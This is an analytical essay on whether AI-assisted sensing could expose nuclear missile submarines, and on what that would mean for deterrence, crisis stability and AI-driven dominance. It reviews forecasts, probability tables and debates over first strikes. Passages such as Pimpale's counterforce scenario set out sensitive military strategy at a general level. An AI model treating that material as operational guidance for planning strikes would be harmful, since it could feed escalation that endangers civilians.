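Large drones might eventually carry the search further out, but the American ones are late. O'Connor, citing a July 2026 report from the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, writes that Boeing's Orca, an extra-large UUV, is about five years behind schedule. Another design, the Manta Ray, may take a decade to enter service. Bruce Jones of Brookings told O'Connor that the United States has "no major operational program for large-scale UUVs", though he thought this could change quickly. China showed two extra-large models at a parade in September 2025. Jones said that outsiders could not tell whether such vehicles worked or were misdirection.

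Software is a further obstacle. Furgolle (2026), writing for the French institute Ifri, judges that the move from automated underwater vehicles to truly autonomous ones is "still in its infancy". Horowitz (2026), however, expects China to accept imperfect systems more readily than the United States, and thinks it could take the lead in fielding new undersea technology over the next 10 to 15 years. He is most concerned about narrow waters such as the Taiwan Strait. The American delays make a drone for every missile submarine unlikely this decade. They are weak evidence about the 2040s, because some of them probably reflect bad management and a weak industrial base, which governments can fix more easily than physical limits.

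### The Australian forecast for the 2050s

The best-known forecast, from a panel at the Australian National University, puts the chance of a transparent ocean by the 2050s at 80 per cent (Bradbury, Bainbridge and colleagues, 2020, *Transparent Oceans?*). The nine authors and four other people met for two days in May 2019. Williams, one of the authors, lists their fields as water policy, marine science, AI, nuclear physics, engineering, national security and complex systems (2020, *Will science and technology make the oceans transparent?*).

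The panel chose ten issues that might affect the answer, including batteries, underwater communication, new sensors and counter-detection (ways for submarines to avoid being found). Each issue had two possible outcomes, each with a starting probability of 50 per cent. The panel then judged how strongly one outcome would make another more likely. It gave a strength of 90 per cent to fields that had advanced rapidly, such as computing, and 75 per cent to those that had advanced steadily, such as batteries. Finally, it added opinions drawn from 16 publications, weighted by reliability. Software called Intelfuze combined these inputs using subjective logic, a form of probability that also records how uncertain each probability is.

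The panel preferred to express probabilities in words rather than numbers, to avoid a false impression of precision. On its scale, "somewhat likely" means 57.5 to 71.25 per cent, "likely" means 71.25 to 83.75 per cent, and "very likely" means 83.75 to 94.5 per cent.

| Assumption | Chance of transparent oceans | Panel's term |
|---|---|---|
| All issues included | 80% | Likely |
| No advantage from geography | 71% | Somewhat likely |
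| No progress in counter-detection | 88% | Very likely |
| No advantage from geography and no progress in counter-detection | 83% | Likely |

Progress in hiding submarines lowers the chance of transparency only from 88 to 80 per cent. Bradbury and colleagues conclude from this that the task of counter-detection "may be insuperable". But the effect is small largely because of how they built the model, in which only three issues directly affect the final answer. The panel gave geography and the integration of sensors a strength of 90 per cent each in favour of transparency, and counter-detection 75 per cent against it. A panel that expected counter-detection to keep pace with detection, as it did when submarines became quieter in the Cold War, would have chosen different weights and got a different answer.

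The evidence going into the model was also lopsided. Every opinion on the detection side was at least 65 per cent favourable, and most were 90 per cent. Bryan Clark's 2015 study supplied evidence on eight of the ten issues and was the only source on batteries, so his view counted many times over. One publication that the panel used to support new submarine sensors was a study of sharks based on DNA in seawater. It shows that chemical and biological sensing is improving, but sharks don't try to hide as submarines do, and finding traces of an animal falls far short of locating a moving submarine.

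The panel called an ocean transparent if sensors could detect large objects such as submarines in it. A disarming strike would require more, because the attacker would have to identify, follow and destroy a whole fleet. The panel's 80 per cent figure is therefore not an estimate of the chance that missile submarines lose their ability to retaliate. Williams calls the model "inherently subjective" and expects new evidence to change it. The model is useful mainly because readers can see and dispute each assumption.

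### Where the forecasters disagree

Jones and David Victor reach a very different conclusion in the September 2026 Brookings report. According to a summary in *Media Monitor* (2026), they argue that underwater physics sharply limits "kill webs", networks of devices that AI would coordinate to find and attack targets. They expect stealth to matter more than connectivity.

The two forecasts disagree about communication. The Australian panel thought it very likely that underwater communication would improve enough for drones to join a dense network of sensors. Jones and Victor think physics makes this the hardest part, and Stefanick estimates that a single ocean would need 100,000 drones, all of which would depend on it. The physical argument is stronger than the panel's, which rests on general progress in the field and four publications. But Brookings qualifies its view with "for now", and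 the Australians were writing about the 2050s, so they could both be right.

Other experts fall between these positions. The Hoover Institution suggests that drones, quantum sensors and seabed sensors might transform submarine operations in the late 2030s and 2040s, but expects the contest between hiding and finding submarines to continue for decades. The historian Norman Friedman, writing for the same Australian project as the panel, concluded that missile submarines would probably become less vulnerable. The sceptics Stefanick and Jones belong to the same centre at Brookings, so their views are also less independent than they look.

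The clearest sign of the American government's confidence in its missile submarines is its spending. Since 2013 the US Navy has ranked replacing them above every other shipbuilding programme. Naval planners can see classified evidence that outside experts cannot, so their choice gives some reason to think the submarines can stay hidden. However, the planners also have an institutional interest in submarines and few alternatives that are easier to hide.

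### What secrecy hides

Until the late 1970s, the US Navy did not mention the trailing of Soviet missile submarines even in top-secret papers, according to the Submarine Force Museum. An outsider relying on public evidence in 1975 would have thought those submarines much safer than they were. A navy that could track an enemy's fleet today would have the same reason to keep that secret, because the enemy would change its patrols or its boats as soon as it found out.

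Companies announce successful trials but seldom report missed submarines or false alarms, and governments may parade drones that don't work. The public record therefore probably exaggerates what individual new sensors can do. It probably also leaves out the most successful tracking operations.

A government's confidence that its submarines are hidden is weak evidence that they are, because it may not know when an enemy has tracked them. The Soviet Navy kept sending Yankee-class missile submarines towards the American coast, apparently unaware of how often American submarines were trailing them.

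## What strategic studies say about crises and advanced AI

Political scientists draw different lessons from the US Navy's trailing of Soviet submarines. Keir Lieber and Daryl Press argue that it shows no way of carrying nuclear weapons is inherently safe. They write in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Computer Age*, a 2017 Belfer Center summary of their research, that the United States at times trailed every Soviet missile submarine on patrol, but the Submarine Force Museum's history records some that slipped through.

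Austin Long and Brendan Green, who studied American intelligence in the same period, also think second-strike forces are more vulnerable than most analysts admit. But in a November 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace interpreted their work as describing a temporary American advantage. The Soviet Navy was slow to change its patrols and make its submarines quieter, and even then the advantage was never large enough for a disarming strike.

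### The argument that deterrence is eroding

Lieber and Press describe three ways to protect nuclear weapons: harden them, hide them, or build so many that some survive. They think all three are getting weaker. A warhead from an American submarine had about a 9 per cent chance of destroying a hardened silo in 1985, and about a 90 per cent chance by 2017. Better sensors make hiding harder, and cuts since the Cold War have left fewer weapons to find. A country that can no longer rely on its silos depends more on its submarines, so any improvement in submarine hunting matters more.

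Lieber and Press's argument is strongest for silos. Snyder and Pelopidas (2019), in *New Era or New Error?*, reply that Lieber and Press give no valid technical basis for thinking American missile submarines vulnerable. A letter on the American Physical Society's website objects that Lieber and Press never compare what hiders and seekers will each gain. The search calculations favour the critics on American submarines. But Lieber and Press's narrower claim, that the strongest countries can keep their weapons safe while weaker ones will struggle, is harder to dismiss.

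### How small a chance of retaliation is enough

Some strategists think even a vulnerable arsenal deters attack, because no sane leader would accept a small chance of losing several cities. *Deterrence and Arms Control in an Era of Rapid Technological Change* places this view at the "optimistic" end of the debate. Denis Healey, a British defence minister during the Cold War, said America's promise to defend Europe needed only 5 per cent credibility to deter the Russians, but 95 per cent to reassure the Europeans. A slim chance of retaliation may likewise restrain an attacker without reassuring the country whose submarines are at risk.

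The size of that chance depends heavily on how many boats are at sea. If an attacker finds each boat independently with probability p, the chance of finding all N of them is

P = pᴺ

| Chance of finding each boat | One boat at sea | Two boats | Five boats | Ten boats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 25% | 3% | 0.1% |
| 90% | 90% | 81% | 59% | 35% |
| 99% | 99% | 98% | 95% | 90% |

Britain and France may be in the first column on an ordinary day, and for them even a mediocre sensor is a serious problem. A country with ten boats at sea can tolerate a mediocre sensor but not an excellent one. As p rises from 90 to 99 per cent, the chance that at least one of its boats stays hidden falls from 65 per cent to 10. The table also understates the risk to large fleets, because it assumes that each boat is detected independently.

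Whether a 65 per cent chance of a survivor deters an attack depends on the attacker's aims. Winter-Levy describes two schools of thought. Most academics hold that a first strike is pointless unless it destroys practically everything, because even a tenth of the Russian or Chinese arsenal would devastate the United States. The other school is damage limitation, which has long been US government policy, and its proponents see a huge difference between losing two cities and losing twenty.

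An example shows how far apart the two schools are. Suppose an enemy has ten boats at sea and no other nuclear weapons, and an attacker has a 90 per cent chance of destroying each boat. If the attacker strikes first, there is a 65 per cent chance that at least one boat survives. A leader who thinks retaliation by one boat is as bad as retaliation by ten would therefore do better to wait unless the enemy is at least 65 per cent likely to attack. A leader who counts the damage boat by boat expects to face one surviving boat instead of ten, so striking first looks better once the chance of an enemy attack passes 10 per cent.

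Real leaders don't decide this way, and the calculation leaves out morality and any doubt about the 90 per cent. But it shows why the same sensor could seem useless to one government and tempting to another. It also shows how fear can reinforce itself, because each side has more reason to expect an attack if it suspects that the other has a low threshold for attacking.

### Why belief may matter more than capability

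In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, the retired American general John Shanahan warns that AI could erode a country's confidence in its ability to retaliate if it reliably located the country's submerged missile submarines. Geist and Lohn (2018) argue in *How Might Artificial Intelligence Affect the Risk of Nuclear War?* that a tracking system only has to seem capable to be destabilising, and that one that nearly works might be more dangerous than one that already does.

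A study for the American research organisation RAND draws on three workshops held in 2017, with 16, 19 and 15 participants, about the world in 2040. The participants were divided between "complacents", who thought the technical problems too hard for AI; "alarmists", who thought even a barely working system would frighten rivals; and "subversionists", who expected opponents to trick the AI. At one workshop, a group made up mostly of nuclear specialists concluded that AI could track an enemy's retaliatory forces. A group that included a prominent AI researcher disagreed, because machine-learning systems are so easy to fool.

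RAND's detailed example is about missiles carried on trucks. An attacker who knows where a truck is must still allow for its movement while the weapon is in flight. Covering the area one truck could reach would take three of the largest American submarine warheads with a ten-minute flight time, but only one or two nuclear cruise missiles fired from nearby. Geist and Lohn make no such calculation for submarines and say only that AI could help bring breakthroughs in hunting them. Their study is therefore better evidence of how governments might react than of whether the oceans will become transparent.

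*A Stable Nuclear Future?* reached a similar view in 2019, drawing on Cold War history and research on automation. It considered AI more likely to be perceived as improving counterforce than to actually improve it, and argued that governments that feared for their second-strike capability would accept riskier automation. One of its three authors, Paul Scharre, worked at the Center for a New American Security, but the paper does not represent the think tank's views.

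Another of the three, Horowitz, has since refined the argument in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* (2026). Horowitz still expects fearful governments to take more risks with AI, but thinks the danger will change over time, because people at first trust a new technology too much, then too little, and finally about as much as it deserves. The first stage is the most dangerous, because a government that overestimates its surveillance might take chances in a crisis. Horowitz doubts that underwater drones will expose missile submarines, and says there is not yet enough evidence to measure AI's effect on nuclear stability.

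### What a frightened government might do

A government that feared for its submarines could send more of them to sea and move its missile trucks out of their garrisons. This would make them harder to destroy, but to other countries it could look like preparation for an attack. The government could also let local commanders launch without further orders, in case an enemy destroyed the capital or cut communications. Britain has a limited version of this arrangement. If a submarine's commander concludes that the country has been destroyed, he opens a letter from the prime minister, which may tell him to retaliate.

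The Soviet Union built a partly automated nuclear launch system, known as Dead Hand or Perimeter. If the system detected signs of a nuclear explosion on Soviet territory and could not reach the leadership, it passed launch authority to an officer in a protected bunker. *Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025) describes a study in which British members of Parliament and two samples of the public considered a future Russian invasion of Estonia, with different kinds of Russian threat. The results gave some evidence, though inconsistent, that people find a nuclear threat more credible when a machine would carry it out. A frightened government might therefore see automation as a way to gain leverage as well as protection.

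Governments can also build new weapons or plan to fire sooner. Geist and Lohn think Russia returned to large silo-based missiles partly because it had lost confidence that its mobile ones would survive. Silos are vulnerable too, so Russia would be under pressure to launch these missiles before an incoming attack landed. They also interpret Russia's Poseidon, a nuclear-armed underwater drone, as insurance against American counterforce strikes and missile defences. These are inferences, and Russia may have had other reasons.

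Launching early is the most dangerous response because warnings can be wrong. In 1983 a Soviet early-warning system gave a false warning of American missiles, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, correctly reported a malfunction. If his superiors had believed that American submarines were about to sink Soviet submarines, they would have had more reason to act on such a warning.

Submarines could also be attacked with conventional weapons. Trinkunas and Lin (2026) note that such weapons may now be able to limit a second strike, which could create incentives to strike first. Torpedoes are an obvious example, and a navy could use them in a conventional war without anyone deciding to start a nuclear one.

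The Soviet experience is more reassuring, since nobody fired early when the Soviet Navy learned of the American trailing missions. But the Soviets had years of peace to adapt, and a government that made the same discovery during a crisis might have only days.

### Restraint and agreed limits

If fear is the main danger, a navy that could find an enemy's missile submarines might be safer leaving them alone. Lieber and Press doubt that such restraint would achieve much. They argue that the United States will keep improving its sensors and precision weapons for conventional war, and that a rival will worry about them whatever Washington promises. They also warn that arms cuts could make a disarming strike easier. The fleet-size formula supports this warning. If an attacker has a 90 per cent chance of finding each boat, a treaty that cut a force from ten boats at sea to five would raise the attacker's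 chance of finding them all from 35 to 59 per cent.

Participants in the RAND workshops thought that AI itself would be hard to control, but that governments might be able to monitor and limit the sensors it needs. For mobile missiles, Geist and Lohn suggest a verifiable agreement not to base certain weapons nearby. The closest equivalent at sea would be an agreement to keep foreign attack submarines and hunting drones out of a zone around a bastion. This might suit Russia or China, whose bastions are fairly well known. It would be useless or even harmful for American missile submarines, because a declared sanctuary would show hunters where to look.

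Such a zone would also be difficult to police. Navies design attack submarines to be hard to detect, so a navy could prove that its boats were outside the zone only by revealing where they were. A defender that caught an intruder might not want to disclose how it had done so. Counting sensors is easier, but the same seabed array can protect a cable, listen for an attack submarine or help to find a missile submarine. Mendenhall (2018), in *Fluid Foundations*, points out that civilian needs such as climate research increasingly drive improvements in ocean sensing. An inspector could not easily tell what a navy was using its software to find in the data.

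More modest agreements would be easier to reach. Horowitz proposes one on incidents between autonomous military systems, modelled on the Cold War agreement on incidents at sea. It could help two navies deal with a drone that strayed too close to a submarine, without limiting what either could search for. Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in November 2024 that humans should keep control of nuclear weapons, and Britain, France and the United States had made a similar commitment in 2022. The Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* notes that governments have not agreed on how to define this principle or hold one another to it. Even if well enforced, the principle would not stop anyone from hunting submarines, but it would rule out one of the worst responses, which is to let AI decide whether to launch nuclear weapons.

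### Whether nuclear weapons limit the power of advanced AI

The security of missile submarines also affects how much power AI could give one country. Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, argue that a secure second strike would restrain even a country with a large lead in AI. The American economy is about 15 times the size of Russia's, yet the United States cannot force Russia to give way on matters its leaders consider vital. AI could widen such gaps enormously without removing the threat of retaliation. A country could remove that threat only by destroying its rival's weapons, disabling the networks that command them, or intercepting the missiles. Lalwani and Winter-Levy think that AI could help with all three, but that a single surviving submarine would probably deny an attacker any meaningful victory.

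In their 2025 paper *Superintelligence Strategy*, Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang expect great powers to fear for their survival if a rival alone builds AI that exceeds human abilities in every strategically important field. According to the summary of their argument in the IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, countries would respond with cyberattacks on the rival's data centres, or even physical strikes. How desperate such a country felt would depend partly on whether its submarines could stay hidden. If its leaders were confident they could retaliate after a nuclear attack, they could fall behind in AI and still have some protection. If they expected AI to expose their submarines in five years, they would have a reason to act while their deterrent still worked, so a crisis could begin before anyone had built the sensors.

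In *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, Pimpale makes the opposite case to Lalwani and Winter-Levy. He imagines a surprise attack in peacetime in the mid-2030s, when most of the victim's weapons are in silos, garrisons, airfields and ports. The attacker would have to find only the handful of submarines at sea, and could miss some of them because missile defences would intercept any surviving missiles. AI would make the satellites, weapons and interceptors cheap enough to build in bulk. Pimpale estimates that a country could do all this within two to five years of gaining a sufficient lead in AI.

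Missile defence is the most important part of this plan, and the furthest from existing technology. By Pimpale's figures, the United States has 44 interceptors, each with a 55 per cent chance of hitting its target. If it fired four at each incoming missile, it could engage 11 missiles, with about a 63 per cent chance of stopping them all. That assumes each missile carries one warhead and no decoys, and that interceptors fail independently of one another. Pimpale proposes thousands more interceptors on the ground and about 100,000 in orbit. Winter-Levy says the United States is discussing a system that could cost around $3.5 trillion over 20 years and might stop North Korea's missiles, but not Russia's.

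A rival would notice most of this construction and could respond by keeping more submarines at sea, which requires crews and maintenance but no advanced AI. Pimpale accepts that defenders would adapt, but expects the country with better AI to adapt faster. He also suggests that an attacker could disguise orbital weapons as harmless objects such as data centres, though a single spy could ruin the plan.

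An attacker might not have to strike. Pimpale thinks a country that openly displayed such a capability could persuade its rival to give in, and Geist and Lohn also say that fear of counterforce could win concessions in a crisis. This weakens the claim that nuclear weapons limit dominance, since a threat can work even if the threatened strike isn't certain to succeed. But a public threat also gives the victim time to adapt and a reason to doubt the threat. Much would depend on which side cared more about the dispute.

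### Whether AI could invent a new way to find submarines

Much more capable AI might discover some trace of a submarine that nobody has thought to look for. LawAI cautions that physics still limits what information can travel through seawater, and that people often imagine AI as capable of anything. These cautions don't rule out a discovery, because nobody has a complete list of the traces a submarine leaves, but a discovery would be only the first step toward exposing submarines.

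Researchers would first have to test a new sensor at sea. Pimpale concedes that even unlimited intelligence stops speeding up research once progress depends on experiments. A navy could save time by secretly testing the sensor on its own submarines, but a rival's submarines have different hulls and operate differently, and no country could rehearse an attack on an entire enemy fleet.

It would then have to put the sensors in the water. AI might make Stefanick's 100,000 drones much cheaper. But if each lasted 12 days, like the large Chinese design, crews would have to replace or refuel more than 8,000 a day. A rival would almost certainly notice, and could destroy or tamper with any drones near its coast. A sensor with a much longer range would need fewer stations and be easier to conceal.

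The most worrying possibility is that AI suddenly gets much better at analysing data a country already collects. Winter-Levy points out that rivals might not know this had happened. Such an advance could take effect quickly and would require no new sensors that rivals could photograph. It would work only if the existing recordings already contained traces of the submarines. Existing arrays mostly watch straits and the approaches to ports, so Russian and Chinese submarines would probably be at risk before American ones.

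The defender could use the same AI, and it has a large advantage because it knows where its own submarines are. It can record a boat at close range and have AI search the data for anything that could reveal the boat's presence, while an attacker must learn from brief and uncertain contacts. If the defender found a weakness, it could change the boat's depth, speed or route within days, though a new hull would take years. Winter-Levy adds that many countermeasures, such as decoys, don't require the best technology. But they work best against sensors the defender knows about. A country several years behind in AI might not discover a weakness until its rival had exploited it.

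The outcome depends on whether AI progress produces a working detection system faster than the other side adapts. Lalwani and Winter-Levy accept that AI advancing from below human level to far above it within months could create dangerous periods. Even then, they expect testing, bureaucracy and doubt to slow an attacker. Lalwani asks whether a president would believe an AI system that reported with complete certainty where all of China's nuclear weapons were.

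Research on automation gives some reason to worry that leaders would trust an AI system too much in a crisis. Horowitz cites experiments in which people used a very reliable but imperfect automated aid. They missed events that the aid failed to flag, and followed its wrong advice even when other, fully reliable instruments contradicted it. The stakes were far lower than in a decision to start a nuclear war, and a president in peacetime would surely be more careful. But scepticism would be harder to maintain in a crisis, with minutes to decide and an AI system that had been right every time before.
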